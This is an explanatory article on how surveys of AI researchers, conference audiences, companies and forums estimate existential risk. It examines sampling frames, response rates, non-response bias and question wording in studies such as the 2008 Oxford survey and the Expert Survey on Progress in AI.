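# Surveys of existential risk among AI researchers and technology communities: sampling, anonymity and question format

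## How a survey produces a ranked list of threats

Surveys of existential risk ask people who know a technology, or who study large disasters, which dangers most threaten humanity and how likely those dangers are. Respondents have included AI researchers, conference audiences, professional forecasters, company employees and members of online forums. Readers usually see the results as a ranked list of threats or a table of probabilities.

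Estimates of existential risk rely heavily on opinion because better evidence is scarce, and there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources on the probability of existential risks. They found that 45% relied at least partly on the subjective opinion of the author or other people, including every source on AI.

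An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This wording follows a 2002 definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which the paper *Existential Risk* repeats. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. A nuclear war or a pandemic could permanently reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, or new technology could let a totalitarian regime take permanent control of the world. In both cases humanity would survive but lose most of what it might have achieved.

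A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large number or share of people, without necessarily ending the species. Researchers choose different thresholds. In their 2008 book, Bostrom and Ćirković put it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts, counted anything above 1 million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic.

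### From a population to a published list

A researcher who wants the opinion of a whole population, such as everyone who works on AI, usually cannot reach all of it and instead invites people from a list, such as the authors at a conference or the subscribers to a newsletter. Statisticians call this list the sampling frame. The textbook chapter *Overview of surveys* explains coverage error, which is a mismatch between the frame and the population. Only some of the people on the list reply.

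Respondents answer each question in a set form, called the elicitation format, which may be free text, a choice from a list, a rating, a ranking or a probability. Some surveys also require respondents to give reasons for a number. Respondents may be more or less frank depending on who they think will see their answers.

After collecting the answers, the researcher combines them into one figure per threat, usually the median, which is the middle answer when all of them are sorted from lowest to highest. If five people put a risk at 0%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%, the median is 2%, and it would still be 2% if the highest answer were 99%. Finally, someone decides which results to publish, in what order and with which warnings.

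*The total survey error framework*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, divides the errors that can arise in this process into problems of representation (whom the researcher talks to) and problems of measurement (what the researcher learns from them). Good work on one does not make up for bad work on the other, so a perfect sample that answers a bad question still yields a bad estimate. Researchers then combine the answers and report the results, and how they do this can change the order of the list even when every respondent was well chosen and answered carefully.

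### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks. It brought together scholars from many disciplines, according to the Oxford Martin School's page on the conference. Participants received an informal questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a five-page report of the results of this small survey.

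The questionnaire listed eight threats, including molecular nanotechnology (a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom) and superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds human abilities). For each threat, the report gives a median probability at three levels of harm. The ranks in brackets are not in the report but follow from the medians.

| Threat | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
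|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% (5th) | 10% (joint 2nd) | 5% (joint 1st) |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% (7th) | 5% (joint 5th) | 5% (joint 1st) |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% (1st) | 30% (1st) | 4% (3rd) |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% (joint 3rd) | 10% (joint 2nd) | 2% (4th) |
| All nuclear wars | 30% (joint 3rd) | 10% (joint 2nd) | 1% (5th) |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% (8th) | 1% (joint 7th) | 0.5% (6th) |
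| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% (2nd) | 5% (joint 5th) | 0.05% (7th) |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% (6th) | 1% (joint 7th) | 0.03% (8th) |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

The 19% in the bottom row is a separate median, not the sum of the rows above it. Some of those rows overlap; for example, nuclear wars are also wars.

The sampling frame was the conference's participants, and the report gives neither the number who answered nor the response rate, so 19% could be the median of fifteen answers or of a hundred and fifty. An appendix plots the individual answers as grey dots, which makes the disagreement among respondents visible.

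Even an informal survey should report how many people could have answered and how many did. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a book talk Soares gave at Harvard. They reported that about 180 people attended, 129 answered beforehand, 113 answered afterwards, and 89 did both, so readers can see how much of the audience is missing from the percentages.

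Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of the calculation, and they acknowledge that some blanks may have meant "zero" rather than "no opinion". Suppose five of seven respondents write 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and the other two leave the box empty. The median is 5% if the blanks are left out and 2% if both count as zero. This seems most likely to matter in the extinction column, since someone who thinks nuclear terrorism could not possibly kill everyone may see no point in writing a number. Readers cannot correct for this without a count of the blanks for each threat.

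The list of eight also limited in advance which threats could be ranked. It left out comets, asteroids and climate, although the conference programme covered all three. Respondents could add threats of their own, and several wrote in totalitarian world government, climate-induced disasters, shortages of resources or simply "other risks". Others suggested asteroid impacts, electromagnetic pulses and contamination brought back by space probes. The report gives no probabilities for these additions, so they could not be ranked, however many respondents had them in mind. Totalitarian world government, one of Greaves's examples of an existential catastrophe without extinction, also fits none of the table's columns.

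Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the numbers "with a grain of salt". They expected the answers to be skewed by the availability heuristic (people judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind), by unpacking bias (people assign more probability to a category when its parts are listed), and by optimism and pessimism. The report does not state whether respondents gave their names, and it includes no reasons for the estimates.

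### Why the order changes with the level of harm

In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, superintelligent AI ranks seventh of eight risks for killing at least a million people, behind nuclear terrorism, but ties for first with nanotechnology weapons for causing extinction. Natural pandemics fall from second to seventh. The same people answered both questions on the same form, so neither the sample nor the date can explain the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom sorted their table by the extinction column. If they had sorted it by the million-deaths column, a hurried reader would have concluded that experts fear war and natural disease and hardly worry about AI.

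The arithmetic behind the shift is simple. For any one respondent, the probability that a threat causes extinction equals the probability that it kills at least a million people, multiplied by the probability that a disaster of that size goes on to kill everybody:

P(extinction) = P(at least 1 million dead) × P(extinction, given at least 1 million dead)

Dividing the last column by the first gives only a rough estimate of the second factor, because the median respondent on one question need not be the median respondent on the other. The result is one in two for superintelligent AI, about one in 25 for wars, about one in 500 for nuclear terrorism and about one in 1,200 for natural pandemics. Respondents apparently thought an AI disaster was fairly unlikely, but very hard to stop once it had begun. Their medians for a billion deaths from AI and for extinction from AI are identical, which suggests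 that they saw little chance of an AI disaster killing a billion people without killing everyone.

In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2020), a reply to Beard and colleagues, Seth Baum argues that estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires judging how severe an event would be, because an event counts as a catastrophe only if it exceeds some minimum severity. A ranking of threats is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the level of harm.

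The wording of the rows also distorts the ranking. For wars and nuclear terrorism, the questionnaire counted all deaths over the century together, while for pandemics and nanotechnology accidents it counted only the single biggest event. This favours war in the first column, because many small civil wars can add up to a million dead, while deaths from separate epidemics are not combined. The difference should matter much less for extinction, where a single event would normally have to cause most of the deaths.

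Such details are often lost when other people reuse the figures. Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates lists the 19% directly below the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, although Ord was estimating the chance of any existential catastrophe by 2120 and the Oxford respondents were estimating only extinction by 2100. Aird also noticed that Beard and colleagues' appendix describes the survey's predictions about single threats as having no time frame. Aird correctly thought this was a mistake, since the first paragraph of the Oxford report gives the date.

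### Probability, worry and priority

The Oxford questionnaire asked how probable each disaster was. Readers often want to learn something else from a list of threats, such as how much the respondents worry about each one or how much society should spend on it. Surveys that ask these questions separately produce different rankings.

The clearest case is the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86%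 choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. For dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73%.

The surveyed researchers probably worry more about deepfakes than about a man-made plague because they regard deepfakes as nearly certain, not because they think them deadlier. Grace and colleagues concede that a scenario might worry people because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or for both reasons, and that the answers cannot show which.

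Saeri and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked experts to rate the severity of 24 AI risks and pick the three that concerned them most. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, while everyone chose their top concerns from the full list.

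Priority ratings reflect probability even less directly. In the ESPAI, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it has now. That is a judgement about present effort, which a person could make whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. The Harvard poll provides a rough check. Before the talk, 93% of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% or more. So at least a third of them called the risk a global priority while putting that probability below 40%.

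Researchers disagree about how a probability should translate into spending. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood times impact and to spend in proportion to the expected harm. Baum objects that the size of a risk matters only where it changes a decision, so an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whether the risk is large or small.

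The likely effect of action matters too. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to assume pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimated chance of catastrophe within five years from competition between AI developers fell from about 17% to 7%, and the estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell from about 21% to 12%. These drops may mean that funding works well against both threats, or that high estimates have more room to fall, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell which.

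The Oxford respondents' recommendations to policymakers only loosely matched their ranking of extinction risks. Several called for nuclear disarmament or smaller arsenals, although nuclear war ranked only fifth as a cause of extinction. They disagreed about emerging technologies, including nanotechnology and AI. Some proposed not funding them at all, while others wanted crash programmes to ensure that the right people developed them first.

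## Which AI researchers are invited and which reply

The 2008 Oxford survey covered attendees of one conference. No complete list of AI researchers exists, so a team surveying the field as a whole has to decide who counts as an AI researcher, find addresses and persuade people to answer.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

Most teams count anyone who has recently published in a leading AI outlet as an AI researcher. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Earlier rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues followed the same rule in their 2019 survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

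Outsiders can check such a rule, and it prevents organisers from picking people whose views they like. However, it gives a student with one co-authored paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory, and it misses engineers at AI companies who do not publish. The choice of venues is also disputed. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that ESPAI left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML answered much like the full sample. This indicates that the choice among technical venues matters little, but not how researchers at the ethics conferences would have answered.

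In 2024, a team at University College London surveyed a wider group of researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team took names from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal accepts them. They listed researchers whose papers were posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. The list includes scientists in other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. About 5% of the respondents said their job involved AI only slightly or not at all.

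Some teams have no list of researchers to invite. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) recruited through advertisements on mailing lists and kept anyone who identified as an AI researcher or had published at one of five conferences. This gave 98 people in one survey and 86 in another. The response rate for such a survey is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many subscribers read the advertisement.

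For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), researchers approached randomly chosen attendees at AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and emailed a survey link to those who agreed. They collected 406 addresses and received 164 complete answers, a completion rate of 40%. The 406 excludes people who refused when approached, so this rate is not directly comparable to ESPAI's 15%.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013, so the answers can be compared to see how much the choice of group matters. One group came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and another from two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted these conferences. The third group was the members of the Greek Association for Artificial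 Intelligence, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
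|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| General intelligence conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The general intelligence conferences account for 20% of the people invited but 42% of the replies, and their participants gave the most pessimistic answers. Weighting the four groups' means by number of replies gives an average of 17%, close to the 18% that Müller and Bostrom report. Weighting them by number of people invited gives 12%, a third less than the reported figure.

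A high response rate does not prove that a sample is good. The general intelligence conferences had the highest rate in the table, but Müller and Bostrom describe the participants at those conferences as committed to a particular view of where AI research should go.

### From addresses to a response rate

Grace and colleagues gathered about 21,800 names for the 2023 round and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They first tested whether payment affected the response rate by offering $50, or the same sum for charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. In their emails, they described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

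O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 authors and wrote to 99,516 of them, chosen at random, in June 2024. They offered no payment and sent two reminders. The table covers both surveys from invitation to analysis, and each percentage is a share of all the addresses the teams wrote to.

| Stage | ESPAI, 2023 | London survey, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
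| Answered at least one question | 2,778 (13.8%) | – |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Kept for analysis | varies by question | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI's published response rate is 15%, not the 13.8% given here, because Grace and colleagues leave out 1,607 addresses that did not work. Dividing the 2,778 responses by the remaining 18,459 addresses gives 15.0%.

The London survey has three possible response rates, and each side in the dispute over the two surveys has picked the one that suits it. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, puts the rate at 4% in AI Impacts' *FAQ* defending ESPAI's methods. Both figures are arithmetically correct. The 4% figure is the most relevant to the London team's published percentages, since these describe the 4,260 people in the final dataset. The fairest comparison between the surveys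 is probably the share who finished, which was 5.3% for the London survey and 13.2% for ESPAI.

The difference between 5,318 and 4,260 is 1,058 people. O'Donovan and colleagues kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, so most of the 1,058 presumably had not done so.

Neither response rate is unusual for a large email survey, though a typical rate can still bias the results. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard that had a response rate of 8%. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. ESPAI exceeded that 10%, and the pilot suggests that money was one reason.

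The 2023 results are the newest that AI Impacts has published from ESPAI. A journal printed the full paper in October 2025. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. The best-known numbers on what AI researchers believe therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT.

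### How far the missing answers could move a result

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. How well this result represents AI researchers in general depends on the response rate.

Suppose a share r of the people invited reply, and a share s of those who reply hold some view. Let q be the unknown share of non-respondents who hold it. The share p among everyone invited is then

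p = rs + (1 − r)q

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, p must lie between two limits:

rs ≤ p ≤ rs + (1 − r)

If 15% of the invited researchers reply and half of them hold the view, the share of all invited researchers who hold it is at least 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%, if no non-respondents do, and at most 7.5% + 85% = 92.5%, if all of them do. The distance between these limits is always 1 − r, where r is the response rate, whatever the respondents say. It is 85 percentage points for ESPAI and almost 96 for the London survey.

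A larger sample with the same response rate does not narrow the worst-case range. If 2,778 people had been chosen at random and all had answered, the usual margin of error would be about two percentage points in either direction. That margin covers only chance differences in who is chosen. If AI Impacts had contacted ten times as many people and received ten times as many replies, the margin would shrink to about half a point, but the worst-case range would still be 85 points wide.

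Nobody believes the extremes, which require every non-respondent to think alike. It is more useful to ask how different the non-respondents would have to be to overturn a particular claim. In ESPAI, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as human extinction, assuming that machines one day outperform people at every task. This is why the median is 5% and not lower. For the median among everyone invited to fall below 5%, fewer than half of them would have to give 5% or more:

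0.15 × 0.578 + 0.85q < 0.5, which means q < 0.486

The median would fall if the figure among non-respondents were below about 49%, nine points lower than among respondents. The drop might be small, but a modest difference in opinion between the two groups would be enough to change the headline number.

A weaker claim, that at least a quarter of the researchers invited see a 5% or greater chance of such an outcome, is much more robust to non-response. It would be false only if the share among non-respondents were below about 19%, a third of the share among respondents. That is possible, but it would require a very strong link between a person's opinion and the decision to reply.

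### Evidence about the people who did not reply

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in the 2019 survey, whose respondents had weaker publication records than non-respondents and more often worked in universities.

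For the most part, the under-represented groups do not seem to hold different views, which limits how much these gaps matter. Respondents in industry and in universities both gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Among those with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave a 5% chance or more to extremely bad outcomes, about the same share as in the whole sample. Respondents who had graduated in Asia gave a median of 10%, so more replies from Asia would probably have raised the estimate. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field.

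The comparison by experience is less favorable to AI Impacts. The share giving at least 5% falls to 51% among people with ten or more years in their current field, and to 48% among those with twenty or more. If all the non-respondents had answered like those with twenty or more years, the median among everyone invited would fall just below 5%.

The larger weakness of this evidence is that it compares groups and does not measure differences within them. A professor who thinks talk of extinction is silly and deletes the email may have the same sex, region and number of citations as a worried professor who replies. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a forum post announcing the results, wrote that many researchers are unconcerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently if they had.

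AI Impacts has three replies to this. The first is that few people could have known they were declining a survey about risk, because the invitation did not mention it. This seems right for most recipients, though Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the emails linked to earlier rounds and gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations. Recipients who followed the links could have guessed the topic.

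The second reply is that few people dropped out. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. If dislike of the subject had kept many people away, one would expect others to leave when they reached the questions about extinction. AI Impacts calculates that even if everyone who left early or skipped the question was among the least worried, the median would still be 5%.

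This argument has some force, but the 95% excludes 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing, about 15% of those who opened it. They could see three pages before having to answer a question, and the third mentioned extinction. The $50 also gave people a reason to continue regardless of what they thought of the questions.

The previous round shows that dropout can affect the results. In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished, and only 559 of the 738 answered the question about good and bad outcomes, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. The share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome was 48% in 2022 and 38% in 2023. If everyone who failed to answer in 2022 would have given less than 10%, the true figure for that year's respondents would have been 36%, and there would have been no fall in 2023. Researchers may also have changed their minds, and AI Impacts invited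 authors from more venues in 2023, but the numbers are consistent with less worried people being quicker to leave. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years.

The third and best reply comes from a question Grace and colleagues asked about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to have answered a survey because of strong feelings about it.

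A rough calculation also indicates that enthusiasts replying in large numbers cannot explain the headline figure. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought about the subject "a great deal", a group that should include nearly everyone who works on AI safety. If all of them had given high probabilities and were removed, the new median would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the original sample. That answer is still at least 5%, because only 42% of respondents gave less than 5%.

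The sample may still lack committed sceptics. If some researchers thought hard about the risk, concluded that it is nonsense and refused to take part, the answers of people who have hardly thought about it cannot replace theirs. Respondents who had thought about the risk "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. Reflection may lead people to worry, but it may also be that worried people reflect more, or that people who reflected and dismissed the idea did not reply.

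Müller and Bostrom asked people to respond even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided", but Hubert Dreyfus refused. Dreyfus, a philosopher known for the book *What Computers Can't Do*, had given a keynote speech at the first of their conferences. He replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and added that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Respondents could tick "never" for the date at which machines would match people in most jobs, and about one in six did so when asked for the year by which this would be 90% likely. In the later questions, however, respondents had to assume that such machines would exist.

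Müller and Bostrom then tried to find out what the other non-respondents thought. They chose 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to reply, which three did. The two highly cited authors expected human-level machines earlier than their group's average, and the philosophy participant's dates fell between the conference group's median and mean. Müller and Bostrom said they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect such machines later, but conceded that the sample was very small.

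Writing again to a random selection of non-respondents is a sound method, because a high enough response would reveal q directly, but three replies out of 28 reveal almost nothing. The 25 who did not reply even to a personal appeal are likely to include the firmest objectors. The comparison also covered only dates, so it offers no evidence on whether non-respondents see less danger.

In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link where they could say why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or less attention to present-day problems. Grace thinks objectors of this kind are unlikely to make up as much as 10% of non-respondents, and that even 10% would have little effect on the results.

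The second part of that is correct for the median. Suppose 10% of non-respondents stayed away on principle and would all have given less than 5%, while the rest resemble the respondents. Then about 53% of everyone invited would still give at least 5%. The median would fall below 5% if objectors made up more than about 16% of non-respondents. Of the 12 people who explained themselves, two (17%) were objectors. Twelve people who chose to answer are too few to establish a percentage, but the result gives AI Impacts little reason to be confident that the share of objectors is below 16%.

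### Funding and recognition of the organisers

Critics also argue that the people behind ESPAI affect who replies and what they say. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded Grace and colleagues, and Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources, and many of its backers regard AI as a threat to human survival. Some researchers told the magazine that these links may have influenced how the survey asks about extinction.

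Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He objected that many were written from the point of view of people who expect doom, and that some required him to assume machines better than humans at every task. The comparison with less thoughtful respondents cannot make up for the absence of well-informed sceptics like him. Another critic, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. Mitchell ignored the invitation because she does not usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work.

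Grace replies that money for this kind of research has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the budget went to paying respondents, and she thinks it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it. She also says she has written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to destroy humanity.

This is a fair answer to the charge of deliberate slanting. Grace and colleagues also registered their analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so outsiders can check the calculations. The answer is weaker against the milder charge that people who consider extinction important will write questions about it, whoever pays them. Grace more or less accepts that description and defends the choice. She told the magazine that there should be at least one survey of whether most AI researchers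 regard existential risk as a concern.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising the organisations behind a survey affects who replies. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. The response rates were all about 8% or 9% before further reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, as she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Equal rates would not settle the question anyway, since a logo might attract some worried people and put off an equal number of sceptics. Her better argument is that the 2016 round also produced a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, when few researchers had heard of AI Impacts.

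In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the two groups who knew the organisers had much higher response rates than the two who mostly did not, and they rated existential catastrophe two to four times as probable. The groups who knew the organisers had chosen to attend conferences on the future or the philosophy of AI, so their opinions probably differed from the other groups' before anyone was invited. Knowing the organisers may still have determined how many of them replied, and therefore how much their opinions counted in the total.

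O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk, a reputation they do not share. They still assume that people interested in questions like theirs were more likely to reply, and they report no comparison between respondents and non-respondents. Their survey therefore cannot serve as a neutral check on ESPAI's sample, even though it has more respondents.

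Grace has suggested a better test: paying some people much more than $50 to reply and seeing whether the answers change. If a randomly chosen group replied at a rate of 50% and still gave a median of 5%, the case for serious bias would be much weaker. If the median fell as the response rate rose, that would be evidence of bias. AI Impacts took a step towards this in 2023 with paid and unpaid pilot groups, but Grace and colleagues report only that the paid group replied more often, not whether its members were less worried.

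## Informal polls at conferences, in companies and on forums

In many polls about existential risk, an organiser puts questions to an existing group, such as the audience at a talk, the staff of a company or the readers of a forum. Statisticians call this a convenience sample, because the organiser picks people who are easy to reach instead of sampling at random. The organiser also doesn't pay respondents or send reminders. Some of the highest published estimates of the danger from AI come from polls of this kind.

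### Who is missing

A poll at an event about a danger probably overstates how much people in general worry about it, because people who find the subject silly don't attend. Sandberg and Bostrom, for example, polled attendees at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a talk that Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A general software or security conference would be a better place to ask, since hardly anyone would attend because of their views on extinction.

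A poll sent to a mailing list or to contacts at several organisations reaches people who did not attend a particular event, but only if they already belong to the field. It misses critics who never joined and former members who lost interest, which probably raises the estimated risk. The organiser may also lose track of how many people received the questions.

A forum poll reaches whoever visits while it is open. *Quick polls on AGI doom* let members of the Effective Altruism Forum give their probability of disaster once artificial general intelligence exists. Frequent visitors are the most likely to see such a poll and to care about it, so the result probably leans towards the forum's prevailing opinion. In the 2024 survey of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, 27% of respondents said the site had featured one of their posts on its front page, a share the organiser thought far too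 high to be typical of users. A forum survey can also miss committed members. In 2012 the LessWrong survey's organiser found that several friends close to the community had not heard of it, because they used the community's chat channel or went to meetups instead.

The direction of the error in a company poll depends on what the company does. People who think AI is harmless are unlikely to apply to a company that works on making it safe, so estimates from safety staff probably run high. People who expect AI to kill everyone may refuse a job building it, so estimates from ordinary developers probably run low.

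The followers of a social media account mostly like what its owner posts, or at least care about the same subjects. This probably pulls the results of the owner's polls towards the owner's opinion. If a follower shares a poll, it also reaches another audience, and nobody can tell who was asked.

### Four polls and their results

The polls in the table all used groups with a strong interest in the danger from AI.

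| Group | Date | Invited or present | Replied | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People working on long-term AI risk | May 2021 | about 117 | 44 | Chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because of (a) too little technical safety research, (b) AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | (a) 20%, (b) 30% |
| Staff of Conjecture | April 2023 | not given | 23 | Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from (a) loss of control over AI, (b) AI in general, including misuse | (a) 70%, (b) 80% |
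| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | – | 59 | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at Harvard | March 2026 | about 180 | 89 both before and after | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | before: 40–60%, after: 60–80% |

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran the 2021 survey. He wrote directly to the institute's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research centres passed the questions on to their colleagues. The figure of 117 people invited is partly an estimate, because the contact at OpenAI posted the invitation in a chat channel with 85 members, asked only those working on long-term AI risk to reply, and guessed how many members that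 included.

Bensinger checked whether his colleagues, who tend to be pessimistic, were overrepresented among the respondents. They made up 15% of the people invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. The difference is small, but 17 of the 44 respondents named no employer, and nobody named DeepMind.

Conjecture is a London AI safety company. In *Conjecture internal survey*, Sala (2023) reports that no employee who responded put either of the two risks surveyed below 10%. The questions set no time limit, although Sala suspects that most people had roughly this century in mind. Sala does not say how many people worked at the company, so the response rate is unknown.

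Sala took the wording from earlier public surveys, and its core matches the ESPAI, in which AI researchers gave medians of 5% or 10%. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between the two surveys. It also does not easily explain why Conjecture's staff were so much more pessimistic than Bensinger's respondents. Bensinger's second question and Sala's first both concern AI that does not do what people want, but Bensinger's covers a wider range of bad outcomes, since the future can be drastically worse than it might have been even if humanity is neither extinct nor disempowered. That should have made Bensinger's figure higher, but it was less than half of Sala's. Opinions may have shifted between 2021 and 2023, but the choice of group probably accounts for much of the difference.

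The 23 answers from Conjecture are also not independent, because colleagues read the same documents and hear the same arguments. Sala asked the staff when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and the most common answers were 2030 and 2035. Sala thinks they were probably influenced by the forecasting website Metaculus, whose prediction at the time was 2031.

The summit was a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism held for leading figures in the field. Attendees answered the survey beforehand, and the published figures cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The question did not mention AI, so the 25% is an estimate for all causes. However, the word "disempowerment" and the respondents' comments suggest most had AI in mind.

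After the results came out, one critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, and that these people represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. The critic also pointed to the reading list, where several widely read memos argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. Of the 59 respondents, 43 then said this danger should get more resources. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the memos were prominent partly because attendees had voted for them.

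The invitations did not necessarily raise the risk estimate. Another commenter listed groups that fit poorly with the summit's mainstream, including academic machine learning researchers, who are probably less worried, and campaigners for a pause in AI development, who are probably more worried. The 25% estimate is very likely too high for technologists in general, but it could be too low for people who campaign or work full time to reduce the risk.

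### The LessWrong rankings

The LessWrong surveys are much larger, and respondents chose among several threats. In 2011 and 2012 the organiser asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. A disaster on that scale would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

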